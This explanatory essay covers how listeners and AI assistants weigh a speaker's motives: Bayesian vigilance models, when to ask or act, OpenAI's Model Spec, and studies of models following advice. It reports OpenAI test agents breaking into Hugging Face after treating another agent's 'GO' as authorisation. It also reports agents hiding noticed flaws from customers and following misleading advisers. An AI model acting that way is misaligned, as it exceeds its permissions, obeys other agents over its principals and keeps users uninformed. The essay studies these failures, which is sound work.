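The speaker imagines a listener who takes words literally and then acts on them. The speaker is more likely to choose a statement if it would lead this listener to actions with a higher combined reward:

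P(statement) ∝ exp(β × expected combined reward)

β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best statement, as it did for the cook in the kitchen game. The vigilant listener then applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. If the listener doesn't know λ or what the speaker stands to gain, it averages over the possible values, giving each the weight it deserves.

We can work through a simple case with the coffee machine. Someone either recommends it or says nothing, and the listener they imagine buys it only if they recommend it. A good machine is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad one −1, and the two are equally common. The speaker may also earn a commission on the sale. With β at 3, a recommendation should leave a vigilant listener with these probabilities that the machine is good:

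| Speaker | No commission | Commission worth 1 | Commission worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares mostly about the buyer (λ = 0.8) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Cares mostly about themselves (λ = 0.2) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The small commission lowers the listener's confidence by about 5 percentage points for the first speaker and 12 for the second. Caring about the buyer therefore protects a speaker's credibility, but not against a large enough commission. A speaker gains by recommending a bad machine once (1 − λ) times the commission exceeds λ, which happens above a commission of 4 for the first speaker and 1/4 for the second. With a commission of 10, even the more caring speaker's advice is almost useless.

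If the commission is 1 and the listener thinks the two values of λ are equally likely, the probability that the machine is good after a recommendation is 0.66. This is less than 0.70, the midpoint between the two answers in the table, because the speaker who cares less recommends more bad machines and so accounts for more of the recommendations. The recommendation also raises the chance that the speaker has the lower λ from 50% to 62%, and this chance rises to 86% if the machine turns out to be bad.

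Oktar and colleagues ran simulations with three options, each worth 0 or 1 to the speaker and, independently, 0 or 1 to the listener. When the speaker said the first option was worth 1, a listener who was sure that λ was 0 learned nothing. The listener believed the statement more as λ rose, and less as the speaker's own reward from that option rose.

The speaker's reward affects how much weight a hint deserves, even though it is unrelated to the listener's reward. The paper compares this to seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on. Rain becomes less likely because the sprinkler already explains the water, even if the sprinkler comes on at random. Similarly, a commission offers another explanation for the recommendation.

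### Do people reason like this?

To test the model, Oktar and colleagues asked 77 adults in the United States to imagine that someone had researched credit cards, recommended one as the best and sent them a link to sign up. The recommender was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner. Participants rated the card on a seven-point scale, then rated it again supposing that the recommender would receive a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up.

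As the model predicts, participants rated the card higher when they thought the person cared more about them, and lower when the bonus was larger (estimated effect −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.11). Bonuses lowered ratings less when the advice came from someone closer to the participant. This is the model's most distinctive prediction, but the evidence for it is weaker (estimate 0.05, interval 0.01 to 0.09).

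The experiment has other weaknesses. Each participant rated every character with every bonus, which may have suggested to them that the ratings should differ. The researchers checked only whether the effects went in the direction the model predicted, and did not fit the model to the answers. Participants were also harsher on strangers than the simulation allowed. Their ratings sometimes fell below neutral, meaning they took the recommendation as a sign that the card was worse than others.

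Other research also shows that people consider motives. Oktar and colleagues cite one experiment in which people interpreted a scientist's misleading evidence more accurately after learning that the scientist was associated with lobbyists.

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Watson and Morgan that compares advice with information that nobody meant to give. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in a picture. The second player could revise their answer after receiving advice from the first player or secretly seeing that player's real answer. Second players moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards an answer they had secretly seen.

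The difference is small, but it runs the opposite way from the archive example, where an invoice is stronger evidence if the user deliberately chose it. A deliberate choice makes a hint more informative when the giver wants the listener to be right, and it can make the hint less informative when their interests conflict. The game's payoffs ranged from cooperative to competitive. (Wu and colleagues also use the vigilance model as a benchmark for language models, which the next section covers.)

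### When to ask and when to act

After an invoice, an assistant that allows for several motives and one that assumes teaching both consider "invoices only" the more likely rule, but they may still act differently. Suppose asking a question counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong guess as a loss of 4. The assistant that assumes teaching puts its chance of being wrong at 20%, so its expected loss from going ahead is 0.8, and it goes ahead. The other assistant puts its chance of being wrong at about 27%, so its expected loss from going ahead is 1.09, and it asks.

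This comparison assumes that the answer will be true. The colleague who wants the archive to go wrong won't say anything false, so if asked whether the reports belong too, they could only tell the truth or evade the question. But if misleading users lie when asked, 14.5% of the answers will be false. An assistant that trusts every answer will then lose 1.58 on average by asking, more than it would lose by guessing. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than one answer in 44 is false.

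Asking directly about the reports is far better than asking why the user chose the invoice, even if the user would answer honestly. "Invoices only" is the best guess if the user is teaching or literal, and no worse than the alternative if the user is misleading, so knowing the motive would never improve the guess. It could only spare the assistant a second question, about the reports, and only if the user was teaching, since the assistant could then safely go ahead. That would reduce the penalty for asking questions by 0.13 on average, but asking about the motive adds a penalty of 1.

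In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of calculation into a method for language-model assistants. The *value of information* is how much an answer would improve what the assistant does next. Some systems instead choose the question that most reduces their uncertainty, which can lead them to ask about things that don't affect the task.

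Their system, REVOIR, first has a language model list things the user might want and score how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts questions, simulates how a user with each of these intentions would answer, and estimates how good its action would be after each answer. It asks a question only if the expected improvement over acting immediately outweighs the effort of asking and answering.

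In a test of planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A system trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR even did around 6% better than a system that always asked.

REVOIR also considers whether the user could correct the assistant afterwards. It found that asking first often had no advantage in a version of a question-answering test that allowed corrections. In the archive example, if the user would notice a wrong guess and could fix it with twice the loss of asking a question, the more cautious assistant would expect to lose only 0.55 by going ahead. It should then archive the invoices, say what it has done and wait for any objection.

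Language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how much real users mind being asked. The method also assumes that the user and the assistant share the same reward. It can handle a vague user, but it would need something like the vigilance model to handle a seller whose goals differ from the assistant's.

### Do assistants ask enough questions?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that language models usually ask too few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often tell when a question is ambiguous, but rarely ask for clarification when someone simply asks it. Giving them related documents makes them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question is ambiguous.

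*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier studies that support the same conclusion. One found that ten language models all asked too few questions, and that the problem worsened as conversations went on. In another, when users left out details that models needed to operate a piece of software, the models tended to make them up.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions with more reasoning effort. A model can also have the right doubts without acting on them, as GPT-5.1 did in the block-building study by Bila and colleagues.

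Part of the reason may be that training rewards answers more than questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A model that picks a year will give a plausible answer and may never mention the other year. The paper proposes a training bonus that depends on whether the request was ambiguous and whether the model asked about it. The model gets no bonus just for not asking when a request is clear.

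*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies models that identify an object from a user's description. The model can ask about one attribute at a time, such as colour, and loses 0.1 for each question. It is meant to ask only when the answer would change which object it picks.

Asking the user more questions can backfire. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares several strategies for handling ambiguous questions, again with a simulated user. The table shows three of them, and its last three columns are averages.

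| Strategy | Correct answers | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special strategy | 63.47% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| DisPO | 64.68% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Asking for clarification | 59.80% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 |

Asking for clarification cut incorrect assumptions by about two thirds, but many of the questions were repetitive or irrelevant, and it led to fewer correct answers. DisPO, a method that aims to balance asking against assuming, produced few unnecessary questions and was slightly more accurate than using no strategy. These results fit the archive calculation, in which it was worth asking about the reports but not about the user's motive.

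### Is it fair to doubt the user?

One objection is that this insults honest people. Of every hundred users who show the archive assistant an invoice, about 85 are not trying to mislead it, yet they all have to answer its question because of the other 15. Silently discounting what someone says is worse, because an honest seller who knows that a machine is good can answer a question but can't easily overcome a suspicion the assistant doesn't voice.

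The assistant's starting beliefs about people can also be unfair. In the credit card experiment, participants trusted strangers less than friends before hearing about any bonus. This is reasonable for someone who knows their friends, but an assistant that knows little about anyone might have to rely on cruder signs. A person it wrongly treated as selfish would struggle to change its mind. If it were certain that λ was 0, it would ignore anything that person said in favour of the machine.

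An assistant doesn't have to suspect a user to have good reason to ask a question. Even if no users meant to mislead it, but more than a third meant their hints literally, the assistant should ask when a wrong guess is four times as bad as asking. Most people probably won't feel accused if an assistant asks whether the reports belong in the archive too.

Being charitable also does little harm in this example. Suppose the assistant assumes that nobody is misleading it, and divides its belief between teaching and literal users in the ratio 7:2. After an invoice it gives "invoices only" a probability of 0.77. It expects to lose 0.94 by going ahead and 1 by asking, so it goes ahead. If 10% of users do mislead, going ahead loses 1.09 on average, which is only 0.09 more than asking. The charitable and the more suspicious assistant behave differently only when the loss from a wrong guess is between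 about 3.7 and 4.3 times the loss from a question. Below that range they both go ahead, and above it they both ask.

Interpreting a hint charitably is riskier when misleading users are common, as they may be among strangers who send emails. If half of all users always misled and the rest were still split 7 to 2 between teaching and literal, the lower limit would fall from 3.7 to about 2.5.

Another objection is that inferring motives amounts to mind-reading, because the assistant has only a few words and a folder to go on. Several explanations will usually fit, and the user can't correct one they don't know about. But declining to speculate doesn't avoid the problem, since taking a hint literally also assumes something about the user. A literal reading may still be easier for users to predict, an advantage the probabilities don't capture.

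The most serious worry is that an assistant could infer permission the user never gave. Suppose the user points to an invoice and mentions that the shared drive is nearly full. The assistant might infer that the user wants it to delete the original files after archiving them. Even if it is 90% sure, the user hasn't agreed to this. Under the ask-or-act calculation, the assistant should ask if a wrong deletion would be more than ten times as bad as asking a question. However, the assistant also has to estimate how bad a wrong deletion would be, and if it is too confident about what the user wants, it may also underestimate the damage.

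Requiring explicit permission for every step would make an assistant tiresome, and the tests above show that asking more questions can produce worse results. A sensible compromise is to let the assistant become more careful based on an inference alone, but require the user's explicit permission before it takes more freedom. After the remark about the drive, for example, it could suggest deleting the files but not delete them.

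### What developers tell their models

OpenAI addresses these problems in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to the announcement of the 29 October 2026 update, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models have to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. They also have to remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

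The Spec warns against two opposite mistakes, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its judgment for theirs. For example, the model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction that the user would change their mind as a decision the user has already made.

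A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec explains how models should use context, such as earlier conversations and stored memories. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the update, describes several rules relevant to hints. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred. It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority.

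When something is unclear, sensitive or high-stakes, the model should ask or state its assumption. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user before paying one with changed bank details. The supplier may have moved to another bank, or someone may be trying to redirect the money. The agent doesn't have to decide which is more likely, because asking the user does much less harm than paying the wrong account.

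Some of the Spec's defaults should not change based on what the model infers a user wants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt that view merely because it thinks they want to hear it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had already explained the reasoning in March. A model can adjust tone and style based on hints, but defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks. Requiring an explicit request keeps any change visible to the user.

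The same post acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. Under the heading "Assume best intentions", the Spec at that time gave the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first making the user justify it. Assuming good intentions in deciding whether to help doesn't require the model to believe everything the user says. An assistant could write the business plan and still check a sales forecast the user included.

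Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's reliance on rules with the greater emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The constitution's approach presumably leaves more of these decisions to the model's judgment, but rules leave plenty to judgment too. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several different principles would support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details may be one such example, since almost anyone would want the agent to ask. That example offers less guidance to an assistant that is 73% sure which files to archive. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a user can't assume that an assistant will ask even when the Spec clearly requires it.

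## Do current language models consider why they are told something?

Language models may not take people's intentions into account, even if their developer asks them to. Studies so far suggest that models can judge a speaker's motives fairly well when asked to, but often overlook those motives while working on something else.

Wu and colleagues tested this in three experiments, each more realistic than the last. The models they used date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

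### From a counting game to YouTube sponsorships

In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles in the circle-counting game from the previous section. Like people, both models moved further towards an answer they had secretly seen than towards the other player's advice. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it, and this difference was larger than in people.

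Asking the models to reason step by step made them easier to influence. In three of four cases, they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, while people moved 34% to 37%. Some of this movement may have been sensible, because the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

The second experiment followed the credit card study by Oktar and colleagues, with scenarios from finance, real estate and medicine. Each of sixteen speakers, one for every combination of four degrees of closeness and four sizes of incentive, recommended an option, and the language model rated how good the option was. In separate conversations, it rated how much it trusted each speaker and how attractive each incentive was. Wu and colleagues put the trust and incentive ratings into the vigilance equations and measured how closely the predictions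 correlated with the language model's ratings of the options, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Language model | Correlation with the vigilance equations | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.705 | 0.861 |
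| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.288 | 0.266 |

DeepSeek-R1's average was low because it did much worse in one of its two roles. When the speaker made the recommendation to DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was 0.793. When DeepSeek-R1 was helping a user who had received the recommendation, the correlation was −0.141, so the model was in effect ignoring who the speaker was and what they stood to gain. The correlations for o1 and o3-mini also fell in this role, by about 0.1. This is worrying because assistants are usually helping a user.

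The high scores are less impressive than they look. Each model rated all sixteen speakers in one conversation, which made the differences between the speakers easy to notice. The equations also used the model's own trust ratings, so the test measures consistency. A model that consistently trusted the wrong people could still score well.

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues collected 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the deal's value to the channel, each in a separate conversation. The researchers tested each model in four ways, depending on whether it reasoned step by step and whether it was judging for itself or for a user. None of the twelve correlations with the vigilance equations was above 0.2.

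Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, paying attention to "their intentions and incentives", raised all twelve correlations. Eight of the increases were statistically significant, but the highest correlation was still only 0.312. Long transcripts seemed to distract the models. When GPT-4o answered directly and for itself, with the added sentence, the correlation was 0.386 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and about zero for the longest quarter.

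A low correlation here isn't always a mistake, because a sponsorship may contain real information about the product, and a listener who uses it should reach different conclusions from equations that consider only trust and incentives. But that doesn't explain why reminding the models about motives made so much difference, so they had probably been overlooking motives to some extent.

### Bad advice from another model

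In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside the test. Then another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation, although the other agent had no power to authorise anything, and ran code it had no permission to run.

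Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give this incident as a reason to study how models respond to advice. They tested six recent models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked on three kinds of task:

- **Web navigation:** follow links to a safe download of a video game without landing on a site that carries a virus.
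- **Online shopping:** choose the best of four listings for the same item while avoiding a scam.
- **Code merging:** choose the one proposed change out of four that safely fixes a security flaw.

Another model, GPT-5, acted as the adviser. It knew the right answer and wrote a new message at every step. The researchers told it either to help or to mislead the model doing the task, which knew only that an external adviser was making suggestions.

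Without advice, the models succeeded 71.2% of the time on average. Good advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and bad advice cut it by 40.6. In the shopping tasks, the models succeeded 21.7% of the time with bad advice, below the 25% expected from choosing at random. Bad advice cut Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 75% to zero in web navigation, but by only 10 points in code merging.

Yet the models could often recognise bad advice. Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 (works completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The models' average rating was −0.47 for the bad adviser's recommendations and 0.54 for the good adviser's. The researchers conclude that the models were naively trusting rather than unable to evaluate the advice. This seems right overall, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated bad advice only −0.17 on average, and in web navigation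 the models rated even good advice at just 0.05.

The results for individual models are also uncertain because there were only four web tasks, ten shopping tasks and ten coding tasks. A single web task can change a model's score in that category by 25 points.

The adviser was also not the user. A model has good reason to defer to its user about what the user wants, and may be more inclined to believe the user about facts. Robinson and colleagues' results concern a stranger's advice on questions with a right answer.

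With the average success rates in this study, a model that trusted every adviser would do better than one working alone as long as fewer than about a third of advisers were trying to mislead it. The models' mistake was relying heavily on advice they would have rated poorly if asked.

### A score for the adviser

Robinson and colleagues built a *vigilance harness*, a program that controls what the model sees and makes it evaluate each piece of advice. At each step, the harness asks the model three questions in separate conversations:

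1. What action does this advice recommend?
2. How good is that action, from −1 to 1? The model doesn't see the adviser's arguments when it answers.
3. What would you do if you had no advice?

The harness also keeps a trust score for the adviser, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. It plays a similar role to the benevolence weight, but the harness infers it from the quality of the advice instead of from what the adviser stands to gain. If v is the rating from the second question, the harness assumes:

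P(rating | good adviser) = (1 + v) ÷ 2

P(rating | bad adviser) = (1 − v) ÷ 2

Bayes' rule combines these with the current trust score to give a new estimate. The harness then moves the score part of the way towards this estimate:

new trust = old trust + 0.5 × |v| × (estimate − old trust)

Suppose the adviser recommends a car at half the price of similar ones, and the model rates buying it at −0.6. Such a rating has probability 0.2 if the adviser is good and 0.8 if the adviser is bad, so the estimated probability that the adviser is good is 0.2. The harness moves the trust score 30% of the way from 0.5 to 0.2, to 0.41.

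To choose an action, the harness compares the trust score with the model's usual success rate on tasks of that kind, which averaged about 0.68 in the shopping tasks. Since the trust score of 0.41 is lower, the model buys the car it would have chosen without advice. If the trust score had been higher than 0.68, the model would have bought the car the adviser recommended.

This protects the model well, but it also makes good advice hard to accept. After one piece of advice with rating v, the trust score is 0.5 + v²/4 if v is positive and 0.5 − v²/4 if v is negative, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A model with a usual success rate of 0.68 will accept the advice only if its rating is above about 0.85, but the models rated good shopping advice 0.65 on average. The harness lowered their success rate with good shopping advice from 91.7% to 71.7%, only slightly better than with no advice.

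The same formula explains the results when Robinson and colleagues set the harness's assumed success rate to 0.2. One piece of advice can't lower the trust score below 0.25, so the harness always followed the adviser in tasks with a single decision. When the advice was bad, the models failed every shopping and coding task.

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a simple warning in the prompt that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative. When the advice was bad, the harness recovered 36.4 points, about twice the warning's 18.1. But when the advice was good, the harness lost 17.2 points, compared with 15.6 for the warning.

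| Set-up | Success with good advice | Success with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, no protection | 91.1% | 30.6% |
| Adviser, warning in the prompt | 75.5% | 48.7% |
| Adviser, vigilance harness | 73.9% | 66.9% |
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The last row is an important comparison because a model can always ignore its adviser. With these averages, the unprotected model does best if fewer than about 32% of advisers are bad, ignoring all advice is best if more than about 39% are, and the harness does best only between those figures. The percentages are rough because there were few tasks, and the harness might be more useful to a model that knows less than its advisers. The harness also records its ratings, so a user can see why it accepted or rejected a suggestion.

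The harness depends on how well the model can rate an action. Robinson and colleagues also tried it on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, where the models were worse at recognising bad moves. The warning in the prompt protected the models better than the harness did in that game. Even with accurate ratings, the harness can't distinguish a malicious adviser from a sincere but mistaken one, because both recommend bad actions. This hardly matters for deciding what to do next, but an assistant that reported its user as a saboteur on this evidence would often be wrong.

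### When the user's suggestion is wrong

People who ask for technical help often describe the solution they are trying instead of the problem they have. Programmers call this the *XY problem*. For example, a driver might ask how to fit a louder stereo when the problem is that the engine has started to rattle.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents go along with such users. The team at Google DeepMind (a different group from the one that studied YouTube sponsorships) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task in six existing tests, usually beginning with words such as "I think". The task didn't change, and the agent was free to ignore the suggestion. The table shows the relative change in each agent's score.

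| Test | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | −22.7% | −11.2% | −26.5% | −37.2% | −25.9% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | −20.5% | −16.1% | −10.5% | −9.2% | −10.9% |
| Longer coding tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | −16.5% | −16.2% | +2.4% | −20.3% | −30.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | −24.2% | −9.1% | −20.0% | −34.4% | −46.7% |
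| Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | −15.9% | −8.7% | −6.3% | −11.6% | −11.2% |
| Combining several tools (MCP-Atlas) | −20.6% | −6.0% | −17.8% | −18.0% | −26.2% |

Scores fell in 29 of the 30 cases. Wu, Li and colleagues then looked at how the agents came to accept the suggestions. Most often, in 54% to 89% of cases depending on the model, the agents treated the suggestion as a fact without evaluating it. They expressed doubts and complied anyway in only 2% to 19%. Some agents later described the user's idea as their own hypothesis, and an agent that has lost track of where an idea came from can't consider why the user suggested it.

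In the customer service test, many agents noticed the problem but did not mention it. They identified a flaw in the customer's idea, or a company rule against it, in their private reasoning in 92% of conversations on average. In 23% to 34% of those conversations, the three Gemini models never told the customer. GPT-5.1 similarly guessed despite its doubts in Bila and colleagues' block-building study.

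A general warning about the XY problem helped in most cases. With it, Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores did not fall on command-line tasks or exam questions, but they still fell by 7.3% in customer service and 9.3% in fixing bugs. The ability to check a suggestion also helped. Agents ordered to follow the wrong suggestion every time still fixed 50% to 61% of the bugs, because they could run the software's tests and correct themselves.

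These results show what agents lose by trusting wrong suggestions, but not what they would lose by ignoring right ones. Every suggestion in the study was wrong, so ignoring them all would always have been the right choice. But a user who has struggled with a bug for an hour may well know which file it is in. Robinson and colleagues tested both good and bad advice, and both of their remedies made good advice less useful.

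A wrong hint can also do harm without convincing the model. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence for the right answer along with a wrong answer from earlier in the conversation. The model gpt-oss had answered 468 questions correctly when it was not shown a wrong answer. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, it missed 67 of these, but it adopted the user's answer on only 19 and declined to answer 34. Models may be easier to convince when they are unsure. In another part of the study, Gemma gave the hint's wrong answer to 160 of the 383 questions it had declined to answer, after the hint was worded confidently.

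The reasons a user gives can also affect a model's answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a user's wrong opinion to probability problems and varied the justification given for it. Models did worst when a language model had written the justification. Some of the strongest models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to it, and step-by-step reasoning did not clearly protect them. This is a problem for an assistant because a detailed explanation would normally suggest that the user is knowledgeable and wants to help, but anyone can now get a language model to write one.

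Users also convey false beliefs without stating them. Suppose someone asks the archive assistant when the office stopped archiving reports. An assistant that just looks for a date has accepted that the office did stop. Linguists call this *accommodation*, and it usually makes conversation easier, since defending every assumption would be tiresome. Robinson and colleagues cite *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance* (2026), by Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky, which links models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs to a lack of vigilance.

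*MedRedFlag* (2026) compares how language models and clinicians answer more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit. Each question rests on a false assumption, so the responder needs to redirect the person asking. The models often failed to do this, even when they had detected the false assumption, and gave answers that could lead to poor medical decisions.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that models may trust others too readily because developers train them on human ratings, which can reward agreement. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) complicates this explanation. It tested 16 models with statements of belief phrased in different ways, and found that models trained to follow instructions tended to go along with these beliefs less than models without that training. Larger models also did so less than smaller ones. None of the models had more than 30 billion parameters,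 so the pattern may not hold for the largest models. Some phrasings were consistently more persuasive than others, which suggests that models respond partly to wording that gives little evidence of whether the user is right.

### What about examples chosen to teach?

None of these studies tests the situation in the archive example, where a model knows that its user chose an example to teach it something. A study that did would have to give models the same examples with different accounts of how the user chose them. Several other studies test similar situations, but each leaves out part of this one.

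Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested whether models use strong sampling. They told models that a computer program had produced certain numbers up to 100, then asked which others it would produce. One set was 93, 43, 83 and 53, which fits both "odd numbers" and "numbers ending in 3". Fifty numbers in the range are odd and ten end in 3, so each example multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower rule by five, and all four together multiply them by 625.

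People strongly preferred "numbers ending in 3", but GPT-4o did not. Across all the sets, none of the five models, which date from 2024 or earlier, strongly preferred the narrowest rule that fitted. When the prompt listed properties of each number, such as being odd or ending in 3, the models began to show that preference, and GPT-4o's answers came very close to people's. The models may therefore have struggled to think of the right rules, as many of the newcomers did in Aboody and colleagues' experiment. In any case, the study involved a computer program rather than a teacher, so it shows how models interpret examples that nobody chose to help them.

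*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests language models on a game in which a player tries to help others guess a number on a scale between two opposites by giving a clue. For the number 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), the clue was "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average. The best models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessed about as accurately as people.

But good guesses don't show that a model considered why the player chose the clue, since "early winter" suggests fairly cold weather however the phrase was chosen. Making the models explicitly calculate what other clues the player could have given did not significantly improve their accuracy. Either the models were already taking those alternatives into account, or the game didn't require it. Comparing the players' clues with phrases picked at random might have shown which.

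In a third study, *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) varied the guidance models got on interpreting messages. Three "directors" told a builder how to assemble a block structure, and language models played every part. Each director saw only one side of the finished structure. The researchers told some builders to take each message at face value, gave others questions based on Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, and gave the rest no such guidance. They report that prompting can improve the results, but that the models still had trouble communicating when each held only part of the information.

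Communication was difficult even when nobody had anything to hide. A single builder who could see every side and had a tool that suggested legal moves ended with 92% to 93% of the structure in place. When directors who could also see every side had to put their instructions into words, the figure fell to between 40% and 46%. A builder may gain little from considering why a director said something if the director is often unclear or wrong. The researchers also trained some models to act as directors, using instructions that builders had acted on in earlier games. But the directors were explaining how to build one structure, not choosing examples to teach a general rule.

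Models may be better at the teacher's half of the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a map of points joined by paths, with a reward at each point, and the route a learner had taken. The learner knew only some of the paths, and the model had to choose one more to reveal. A good choice depends on working out what the learner doesn't know. If the learner missed a large reward one step away, they probably didn't know the path to it.

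Most models chose more like a teacher who makes this inference than like one who just points out paths to large rewards. People were more mixed, and many used the simpler rule. In an earlier study, people taught better when they were first asked to mark the paths the learner probably didn't know. The models marked these paths well, but doing so did not reliably improve their choices.

Harootonian and colleagues warn that the models could have learned a shortcut that produces the same choices without considering what the learner knows. The study also didn't ask the models to act as learners and reason from a teacher's choice back to what the teacher meant. A model may not do this even if it reasons about its learner when teaching.

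The archive example could test this directly. A researcher would show a model the folder and the invoice, and vary only what the model is told about how the user picked the invoice. The model should give "invoices only" a probability of 1/2 if it is told that the user picked at random from the whole folder, 2/3 if the user picked at random from the files that belong, and about 4/5 if the user chose the invoice to teach the rule. The researcher should also check which files the model then archives and whether it asks first, because the models in Robinson and colleagues' study could rate advice sensibly and still act on bad advice.
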